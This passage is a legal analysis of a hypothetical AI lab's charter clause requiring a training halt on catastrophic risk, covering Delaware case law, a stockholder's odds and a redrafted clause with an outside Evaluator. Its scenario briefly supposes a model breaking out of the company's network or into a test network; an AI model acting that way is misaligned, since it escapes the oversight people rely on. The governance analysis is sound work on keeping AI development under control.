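But section 365(b) protects decisions about how to balance interests, while the clause limits the board's authority to continue training. If the board could conclusively decide whether the limit applied, the clause would do little to constrain it. Judges routinely decide whether a condition in a contract has occurred, and the specimen clause does not leave that decision to one of the parties.

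No decision in this line of cases settles how far a court should defer to a board on a charter trigger like this one, though *Dollens* offers some guidance. Under the settlement in that case, Goosehead's board could act without the founders' group's approval if it "should reasonably determine" that its fiduciary duties required it to. Laster observed that the group could challenge that determination in court under an objective reasonableness test, which is stricter than the usual deference to directors. If a court reviews a board's determination that closely when the document assigns the decision to the board, it has little reason to defer more when the document does not mention the board.

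A judge would probably (60%) decide independently whether the risk was catastrophic, while giving some weight to the board's reasons. Whitlock would then have to prove within weeks, through expert witnesses, that a model only forty people could use posed such a risk. Even if the judge was willing to decide the question, her chance of showing that a catastrophe was probable would be no better than even, so her overall chance on this issue is about 30%. It would be higher if the minutes showed that the directors had privately accepted the evaluators' view.

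### When are safeguards adequate, and who ends the halt?

If the judge finds that the risk is catastrophic, Halden would argue that limiting access to the model to forty employees was an adequate safeguard, so the halt had already ended. Whitlock would reply that safeguards are adequate only if they address the danger the evaluators found, and that keeping outsiders away from the model does not stop it from breaking out of the company's network.

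A judge reading "adequate safeguards" would have no standard wording to compare it with, whereas Veasey did in the Kaiser case. The clause also doesn't name an outside certifier. Section 366 of Delaware's PBC statute lets a charter require a third-party standard or certification for the company's public benefit, so drafters had an example to follow.

If the clause sets no standard and names no certifier, a judge who rejected the board's view would have to design a safety program for an AI lab and then supervise it. Courts of equity avoid orders like that when they can. A judge would probably (70%) accept an informed and documented finding by the board that the lab's safeguards were adequate, by analogy with the deference in section 365(b).

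The word "until" limits that deference. It makes sense only if the safeguards come before the restart, so the board could not declare that none were needed. Halden's board also did not decide on March 9 whether its safeguards were adequate, because it had found no catastrophe. A judge would give less weight to an argument that Halden's lawyers developed for the lawsuit than to a finding by the directors. But the board could correct this by meeting again, hearing from its experts and making the finding. Whitlock might therefore win an order to halt that lasted only until the next board meeting.

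### Does the merger breach the clause?

This is Halden's strongest point. Merging is not training, and the clause does not mention mergers or give anyone a right to consent to them. The doctrine of independent legal significance also protects a merger that complies with section 251.

Laster illustrates the doctrine with two decisions about accumulated unpaid dividends on preferred stock. In *Keller v. Wilson & Co.* (1936), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could not cancel such dividends by amending its charter. In *Federal United Corp. v. Havender* (1940), it allowed a company to eliminate them through a merger. If a merger can eliminate accumulated dividends, it can probably eliminate a duty to stop training. Laster also lists mergers among the ways a company can always change its charter.

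Whitlock's best argument is that the halt was already due before the merger. A company cannot escape a debt by merging, so perhaps it cannot escape this duty either. But in *Cecilian*, the court limited similar statutory language to obligations owed to outsiders, and Whitlock's right comes from owning stock. *Avatex* does not help her much, because the investors in that case had a right to consent to the repeal of charter terms "by merger".

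Halden's status as a PBC adds no special voting requirement. As first enacted, section 363 of the PBC statute required the approval of 90% of each class of stock before an ordinary corporation could make certain changes. The current section restricts only mergers with nonprofit corporations that have no stock.

The merger therefore very probably would not breach the clause (90%). Whitlock would do better to argue that the directors acted inequitably by using a merger to escape a safety duty, or that they had personal conflicts of interest. Under *Volgenau*, she should ask for the injunction before the merger closes. The old charter would still bind Halden until the merger closes.

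### The strongest case for a broad reading

Whitlock could also make three general arguments for her readings. First, the clear-expression rule should not apply, because the halt is not a stock preference. Second, Halden's public benefit, safe AI, is part of the clause's context. The Delaware Code requires a PBC "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner" and counts the "reduction of negative effects" as a public benefit. Third, Halden wrote the clause and sold stock under it, so under contra proferentem its vagueness should count against the company.

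The argument about Halden's purpose is weaker than it sounds because a PBC's duty to balance interests supports both caution and revenue. The statute also enforces that duty lightly. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest does not breach the duty of loyalty by balancing badly, unless the charter provides otherwise. The purpose can help a court reject a reading that makes the halt pointless, but it does not show how large a risk must be to count as catastrophic.

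Contra proferentem raises a harder problem because it protects investors' reasonable expectations. Kaiser's preferred holders all owned the same convertible stock and had the same interest in what it would convert into. Halden's stockholders also own the same stock, but they may have bought it for opposite reasons. Whitlock may have accepted a lower return because the company had promised to stop in an emergency, while a pension fund may have bought shares because it expected Halden to build the best models and thought a halt unlikely. Neither investor wrote the clause, but if the judge reads it against "the company", the pension fund bears part of the financial cost.

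Veasey quoted a scholar's remark that investors "constitute a diverse group", which makes their expectations hard to determine. He therefore asked what a reasonable person in the investors' position would have thought the text meant, rather than what any particular investor wanted. That test takes both kinds of Halden investor into account, because both could read the charter before they bought.

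A reasonable buyer would have seen that the clause could cost money, so the pension fund could not fairly expect it to have no effect. That buyer would also have seen that the halt applied only to a "catastrophic" risk and that an ordinary majority could remove it, so Whitlock could not fairly expect it to apply after every alarming test result. The expectations of people outside the company do not count under this legal standard because they bought no shares, even though they might suffer most from a dangerous model.

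Contra proferentem would therefore help Whitlock most on "frontier training", where Halden's reading would let it keep strengthening the model that caused the alarm. The rule would help her less with the subsidiary, because a reasonable buyer might know that companies and their subsidiaries are legally separate. It would not help her prove that a catastrophe was likely, because that is a question of fact. Courts also apply the rule only as a last resort.

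This analysis could change if Halden had told every investor that it would stop all work on any model that crossed the threshold. The pension fund and Whitlock would then have read the same promise, and the judge could give the clause that meaning without choosing between them, much as Strine was prepared to rely on the bank's sales material in the Morgan Joseph case.

### How the case would probably end

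To stop the run, Whitlock must persuade the court that it counts as frontier training (70%), that the clause reaches the subsidiary (40%), and that there is a catastrophic risk (30%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 8%. Her chances are higher than that to the extent that a judge who reads one part of the clause broadly is more likely to read another part the same way, but the dispute over safeguards and the cost of interrupting the run lower them. Her chance of getting a preliminary injunction against the training is therefore about one in ten, and her chance of using the clause to stop the merger is lower still.

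Most of that weakness arises because the specimen clause doesn't make clear who must act or who decides. If the clause had covered subsidiaries and made the evaluators' finding the trigger, Whitlock would have started with the 70% argument about reinforcement learning, and the main remaining dispute would have been over safeguards.

Whitlock's claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss (70%), as the Series B holders' contract claim did in *Cedarview*. She could then demand the minutes of the March 9 meeting and question the evaluators under oath. But by then, the six-week run would probably be over.

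## Which drafting habits survive a narrow reading?

A drafter can fill most of the gaps that hurt Whitlock's case with wording that Delaware courts have already enforced or explained. The table compares weak wording, taken from the specimen clause or from terms that failed in court, with wording that courts are more likely to enforce. The "Evaluator" is an outside testing organization named in the charter, and a model's "weights" are the numbers that training adjusts.

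| Subject | Words likely to fail | Words likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Routes around the clause | "by amendment or otherwise" | "by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise" |
| Who must stop | "the Corporation shall halt" | "shall not train, or permit any subsidiary or contractor to train" |
| What must stop | "frontier training" | "any process that changes a model's weights" |
| Trigger | "pose a catastrophic risk" | "the Evaluator finds that the model passed a listed test" |
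| Review by a court | "final and binding" | "binding on questions of fact, except for fraud, bad faith or manifest error" |
| End of the halt | "until adequate safeguards are in place" | "until the Evaluator states in writing that the model no longer passes the test" |
| Protected text | "this duty" | "this duty, its definitions and its list of tests" |

### Routes around the clause

The *Avatex* phrase, "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", does not mention conversion, which is how The Trade Desk became a Nevada corporation. An AI developer incorporated since August 2022 cannot rely on section 266(k) to cover conversions, so its charter has to mention them.

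Restricting changes to "this certificate" is not enough to cover a conversion. Fioravanti noted that conversions are not among the filings that section 104 of the DGCL lists as part of a certificate of incorporation. A drafter can avoid this problem by restricting conversions as well as changes to the document.

Catch-all phrases are a poor substitute for a list. "Or otherwise" failed in *Sullivan*, and "similar transaction" failed in a 2013 case about the game company Activision, whose charter term covered a "merger, business combination, or similar transaction". As Fioravanti recounts, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the term did not cover the company's purchase of a holding company that controlled 38% of Activision's stock, because the "inert" holding company was not a business. Opening a clause with "notwithstanding" did not widen it in the Trade Desk and UPS cases either.

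A catch-all that describes a result, like the one elsewhere in The Trade Desk's charter, is more promising. For example, a halt clause could cover any transaction that would leave someone free to train the company's models during a halt.

A company could also sell its models to a developer whose charter has no halt clause. *Stream TV* suggests that "sale, lease or other disposition" would cover an outright transfer. But a company that licenses a model still owns it and could argue that it has not disposed of anything, so the clause should mention licenses. The clause should also cover the transfer of a single model, since one limited to "substantially all" assets might not.

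### Subsidiaries and contractors

In *ION*, a limit on subsidiaries did not bind the parent. In *Sunstates* (2001), the charter barred the company from buying back its own shares while it owed preferred dividends, so its subsidiaries bought them. According to Business Law Today, the Court of Chancery held that the restriction did not apply to the subsidiaries, and noted that the investors could have added "or permit any subsidiary of the company to take any such action".

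A halt clause therefore has to cover both the parent and its subsidiaries, and it should also cover companies that the developer hires or only partly owns. ION's terms, as Strine quoted them, defined a subsidiary as a company in which ION held most of the voting stock, so INOVA stopped being one when ION sold 51% of it. An AI developer could likewise move its training into a joint venture in which it held 49%. A promise not to "pay, license or otherwise enable" anyone to train the models would cover that arrangement, because it restricts what the developer does, however much of the other company the developer owns.

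### Definitions that a witness can check

Aurion's charter did not define "acquire". Alcon relied on dictionaries, but McCormick relied on how the DGCL and accountants treat a reverse split. Neither source would help much with "training", so each side would hire experts to explain what the word means.

The safest definitions depend on facts that a witness can check in the company's records. Engineers can establish whether a process changed a model's weights, how many calculations it used and when it stopped, but they would have more trouble establishing whether a model was at the "frontier". The clause should cover unreleased models, copies and later versions. If it sets a threshold, it should count all the computing power used on a model and its predecessors. Otherwise, the company could split a large run into two smaller ones, much as Basis priced its shares just above the threshold in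 Amazon's stock.

The clause should also define "halt". Without a definition, Halden could let a run continue to its next planned pause and call that halting. A deadline of "within 24 hours" leaves less room for argument than "promptly".

### Prohibitions and consequences

"Shall not train" is safer than "shall halt". A company could stop a run, restart it a week later and claim that it had obeyed an order to halt, whereas a prohibition applies every day until it ends. The prohibition also fits the Moelis decision, which treats acts "specifically prohibited" by a charter as void, although a judge might still find the training voidable.

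Even a clear breach does not guarantee an order to stop. Strine later explained that the Court of Chancery refused Fletcher an injunction over the ION note partly because damages could be an adequate remedy. If a court treated a halt clause this way, a rich enough company could pay damages and keep training.

The charter can state that money cannot repair a breach. A judge would still weigh the equities, but the company would be arguing against its own charter. The charter can also require the company to delete any weights it produces during a halt, a remedy that would still be useful after a six-week run had ended.

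Each side in a Delaware lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, but Alcon recovered its fees in the proxy dispute because the voting agreement awarded them to the winner. A halt clause could likewise promise fees to a stockholder who obtains a court order. The stockholder's lawyers could then be paid without having to prove that stopping a profitable training run had benefited the company.

The proxy dispute also shows why each duty should be enforceable on its own. Aurion argued that even without the proxy, a separate sentence barred Alcon from voting shares above the 19% threshold. But the next sentence let Aurion's executives vote those shares "instead", and McCormick held that this word linked the two sentences, so the voting limit ended with the proxy. For example, a halt clause should make clear that its limits on mergers survive even if a court refuses to enforce the Evaluator's role.

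### Who decides, and what a judge can review

Calling a decision "final and binding" does not always make it so. Jason Terrell, a former director of the drug developer Kiromic, had options to buy about a million shares. Kiromic argued that a later agreement had canceled them. That agreement sent disputes about its interpretation to a board committee, whose decision would be "final and binding". The committee sided with the company without giving reasons, and the Court of Chancery dismissed Terrell's lawsuit.

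The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc.* (Traynor, 2023), holding that the committee could interpret the agreement first but that a court then had to decide the legal questions for itself. Courts defer much more to an expert who decides a factual question in their own field. Traynor's example was an appraiser's valuation, which the Court of Chancery would overturn only for bad faith or similar misconduct.

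A halt clause should divide the work the same way. An outside evaluator can decide whether a model broke into a test network, and a judge can decide what "covered model" means. Letting the board decide whether the halt has been triggered is riskier. Traynor noted that a party with discretion under a contract must use it reasonably and in good faith, but careful directors who sincerely doubted the danger could meet that standard and still continue training.

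The clause also has to describe the evaluator's role, as two 2026 rulings show. Both concerned earnouts, extra payments that a buyer owes if the business it bought does well. In *Fortis v. Stillfront*, the contract sent disputes over "calculation of the earnout amount" to an accounting firm. *Delaware Supreme Court Guidance on ADR Provisions to Resolve Earnout Disputes* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Delaware Supreme Court classified this process as arbitration. The firm could therefore also decide whether the buyer had acted in bad faith, a question that involved no calculation.

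In August, the Court of Chancery reached the opposite result in a dispute over the sale of a video monitoring business, even though the contract called the accountant's decision an "arbitration award". According to Wachtell Lipton (2026), the accountant could measure revenue and interpret terms tied to the calculation, but the court would decide whether the buyer had broken its other promises.

Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces the Importance of Precision in Drafting ADR Provisions* (2026) advises drafters to identify the decision-maker, the types of dispute it can decide and the scope of its authority. Wachtell Lipton adds that the contract should state who resolves disagreements about that scope. Stradley Ronon's *Expertly Avoiding Arbitration Pitfalls in M&A* describes an agreement that had an accountant act as an expert, not an arbitrator, and let a court review the result only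 for "manifest error". Those terms would suit an AI evaluator, because an evaluator is qualified to test models but not to interpret charters.

The evaluator's tests also need a deadline, because the company could delay them by withholding access to its models. The charter can treat a test still unfinished after fourteen days as a finding of danger.

### Ending the halt and changing the clause

Investors have lost protections by overlooking who could end them. According to Business Law Today, Series B holders at Mary's Gone Crackers lost their veto through a conversion that needed only a majority of the two preferred series combined. Series A holders had that majority. The court noted that the drafters could have required Series B's consent to the conversion. A halt clause should specify who can end the halt and what that person must find first. It should also bar the board from ending the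 halt on its own.

Under *Centaur*, a drafter who wants to require a higher vote for amendments has to leave no doubt about it. That vote should be required to change the definitions as well as the duty, because FemtoMetrix's stockholders got around a veto by changing sections it did not cover. If a class of stock holds the veto, those shares should not be convertible or redeemable while the clause is in force. McCormick cited a 1990 decision in which preferred stock lost its protections because it was redeemed before a merger took effect.

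Where they can, drafters should use phrases that courts have already interpreted, and they should make any departure from those phrases obvious, as Stream's charter did with "other disposition". The word "waive" is also worth copying from the terms of Avatex's Series A stock, which, as Veasey quoted them, covered attempts to waive charter provisions as well as to amend or repeal them.

### Habits of doubtful value

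A purpose recital, such as "this Article exists to prevent catastrophic harm", can help a judge choose between two reasonable readings, but it does not add a duty. Alcon gained nothing by appealing to the purpose of its veto. A recital can even narrow a clause. If the recital mentions only cyberattacks, the company could argue that the halt does not apply to biological weapons.

A general promise not to undermine the clause is no more reliable. Protective provisions often include a "no impairment" term, a promise by the company not to impair preferred stockholders' rights. According to Business Law Today, the Court of Chancery refused in *WatchMark* (2004) to use such a term to fill gaps in a list of acts that required consent.

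"Including without limitation" prevents a list of examples from being read as complete, so "training, including without limitation pretraining" could still cover reinforcement learning. But that wording would not cover a method that a judge did not consider training. The phrase is harmless if the list already includes the examples that matter most.

Open standards such as "reasonable" work better for procedures than for triggers. A judge can decide whether a company gave its evaluator reasonable access by looking at what the tests required, but would find it much harder to decide whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk." If the board must decide, however, "reasonably determines" is better than "determines" because it invites a judge to apply an objective test.

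The most tempting shortcut is an instruction to resolve every doubt in favor of halting. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on such an instruction in a charter, so arguments about it have to rely on related cases.

The best argument for following the instruction is that a charter is a contract and section 102(b)(1) gives drafters wide freedom. The clear-expression rule requires them to put their wishes into words, and the instruction does that. Courts already use presumptions to settle close cases. In the Aurion proxy dispute, McCormick wrote that the presumption in favor of voting rights made outside evidence unnecessary. If a judge-made presumption can settle what a contract means, one that stockholders put in their own charter arguably can too.

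The company would reply that interpreting a legal document is the judge's job, and that in *Terrell* the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a contract remove that job from the courts. This reply is only partly convincing, because the instruction tells the judge how to resolve an ambiguity and does not prevent judicial review.

A stronger objection is that the instruction might never apply. Fioravanti refused to apply contra proferentem because he found no ambiguity in The Trade Desk's charter. A judge who thought "training" plainly excluded reinforcement learning would have no doubt to resolve. *WatchMark* suggests that a court would not use the instruction to add a missing reference to mergers. And if a court took "every doubt" literally, the company would have to stop whenever anyone raised an alarm, which its stockholders probably did not want.

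A court would probably follow the instruction (65%) if two readings were equally reasonable and nothing else favored either one, but that situation is uncommon. A default about facts would be more useful. The charter can treat a model as having crossed the line whenever the evaluator cannot tell whether it did. This would not require the judge to read charters differently.

### The price of precision

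If a charter mentions a transaction in one section but not in another, the omission looks deliberate. Aurion's charter referred to stock splits in other sections but not in the clause on acquiring shares, and McCormick wrote that this was "likely enough" to defeat Alcon's argument. A drafter who lists three training methods should expect someone to argue that a fourth was left out on purpose.

This is a serious problem in AI, where methods change quickly. A halt that covered only pretraining would miss the large gains developers now get from reinforcement learning. A definition based on weights would miss a system that improved by keeping notes, building itself better tools or spending longer on each problem. A ban on "any activity that makes a model more capable" would cover all of these, but it might also cover routine software updates, and the company would have a reason to go to court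 over each one. A broad halt can also block repairs, because engineers may need to train a model further to remove a dangerous ability.

A narrow definition is usually better for the duty to stop, because a company under commercial pressure will look for ambiguous wording. But the charter needs a way to keep the definition current. Section 102(d) lets the charter refer to outside facts, such as a list of tests that an independent body updates. A binding expert decision can establish whether a new method has the same effect as the listed ones.

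### The specimen clause, redrafted

The following version is also hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. Schedule A, which would be part of the charter, names an independent Evaluator and lists the tests and the results that trigger a halt.

> **1. Definitions.** "Covered Model" means any AI model, released or not, that the Corporation or a Controlled Entity owns or has the right to change, if the training of that model and its predecessors has used more than 10²⁶ calculations. It includes every copy and later version. "Train" means to change a model's weights by any method, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or to use one model's output to change another model's weights. It also means to use any other method that the Evaluator finds has raised a Covered Model's score on a Schedule A test by at least one-tenth. "Controlled Entity" means any entity that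 the Corporation directly or indirectly controls. "Trigger Result" means a result listed as such in Schedule A, or in any later list that the Evaluator publishes to add tests.
>
> **2. Trigger.** The Evaluator shall test every Covered Model at least once every 90 days, and the Corporation shall give it the access it needs. Within 14 days after each test is due, the Evaluator shall state in writing whether the model reached a Trigger Result. If the Evaluator does not do so, or cannot tell, the model counts as having reached one.
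>
> **3. Halt.** Within 24 hours after the Evaluator reports a Trigger Result or section 2 presumes one, the Corporation shall stop all Training of Covered Models. Until the halt ends, it shall not Train any Covered Model, shall not permit any Controlled Entity to do so, and shall not pay, license or otherwise enable anyone else to do so. The Evaluator may approve specific Training in writing if its only purpose is to remove the ability that caused the halt.
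>
> **4. End.** The halt ends only when the Evaluator states in writing that the model, under safeguards that the Corporation will keep in use, did not reach a Trigger Result in two rounds of tests at least 14 days apart. The board may not end, shorten or suspend the halt.
>
> **5. Review.** The Evaluator acts as an expert and not as an arbitrator. Its findings of fact bind the Corporation and its stockholders except in cases of fraud, bad faith or manifest error. The Court of Chancery decides what this Article means, without deference to the board or the Evaluator.
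>
> **6. Protection.** Without the affirmative vote of the holders of at least 80% of the voting power of all outstanding stock, the Corporation shall not:
>
> (a) amend, alter, repeal or waive any part of this Article or Schedule A, whether by merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise;
>
> (b) take part in any merger, consolidation or conversion, whether or not the Corporation survives it, unless the resulting entity's charter contains this Article and continues any halt; or
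>
> (c) sell, lease, license, transfer or otherwise dispose of the weights of any Covered Model, unless the recipient first agrees in writing to obey this Article.
>
> **7. Breach.** Training in breach of this Article is beyond the Corporation's powers and causes harm that money cannot repair. Any stockholder may ask the Court of Chancery to stop it. The Corporation shall delete all weights that result from the breach, and shall pay the reasonable legal fees of a stockholder who obtains an order.
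>
> **8. Separate duties.** Each duty in this Article applies even if a court refuses to enforce another.

### The five disputes under the new text

Suppose Halden's charter had contained this version, the model was above the computing threshold, and the outside Evaluator reported a Trigger Result on March 2. The other facts stay the same.

| Dispute | Under the new text | What could still be disputed |
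|---|---|---|
| Is reinforcement learning covered? | Settled. Section 1 mentions it. | Whether an unlisted method raised a test score by one-tenth |
| Is the subsidiary's run covered? | Settled. Halden controls Halden Compute. | Whether Halden "enabled" training by a company it did not control |
| Who decides that the danger is great enough? | Mostly settled. The Evaluator decides the facts. | Whether the Evaluator made a manifest error |
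| When are safeguards adequate? | Mostly settled. The Evaluator decides after two rounds of tests. | Whether training that the Evaluator approved went beyond repair |
| Can Halden merge out of the halt? | Settled, unless 80% of the voting power agrees. | Whether the directors reached 80% fairly |

Whitlock's chance of getting a preliminary injunction against the run would rise from about 10% to about 70%. The 70% figure assumes a 95% chance of winning each of the first two disputes, an 85% chance that the Evaluator's finding survives review, and a 90% chance that the judge then orders Halden to stop.

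Halden's best remaining defense would be to challenge the finding by arguing that the Evaluator tested the wrong version of the model, or that an employee's help made the result invalid. Whether someone helped is a question of fact, but the judge would decide afresh what "help" means under Schedule A. A company could also choose a lenient Evaluator before anyone bought its stock, and the clause would then require an 80% vote to change that choice.

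Halden's directors could weaken the 80% requirement by issuing new voting shares to investors who wanted the halt removed, and a stockholder who objected would have to challenge the issuance as a breach of the directors' fiduciary duties. The requirement also makes honest mistakes hard to correct. If Schedule A listed a test that harmless models passed, holders of just over 20% of the votes could stop the company from removing it.

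The clause also does not bind Halden's employees personally. Engineers could resign, join a competitor and train a similar model there, as long as they did not take Halden's weights or act with Halden's help.
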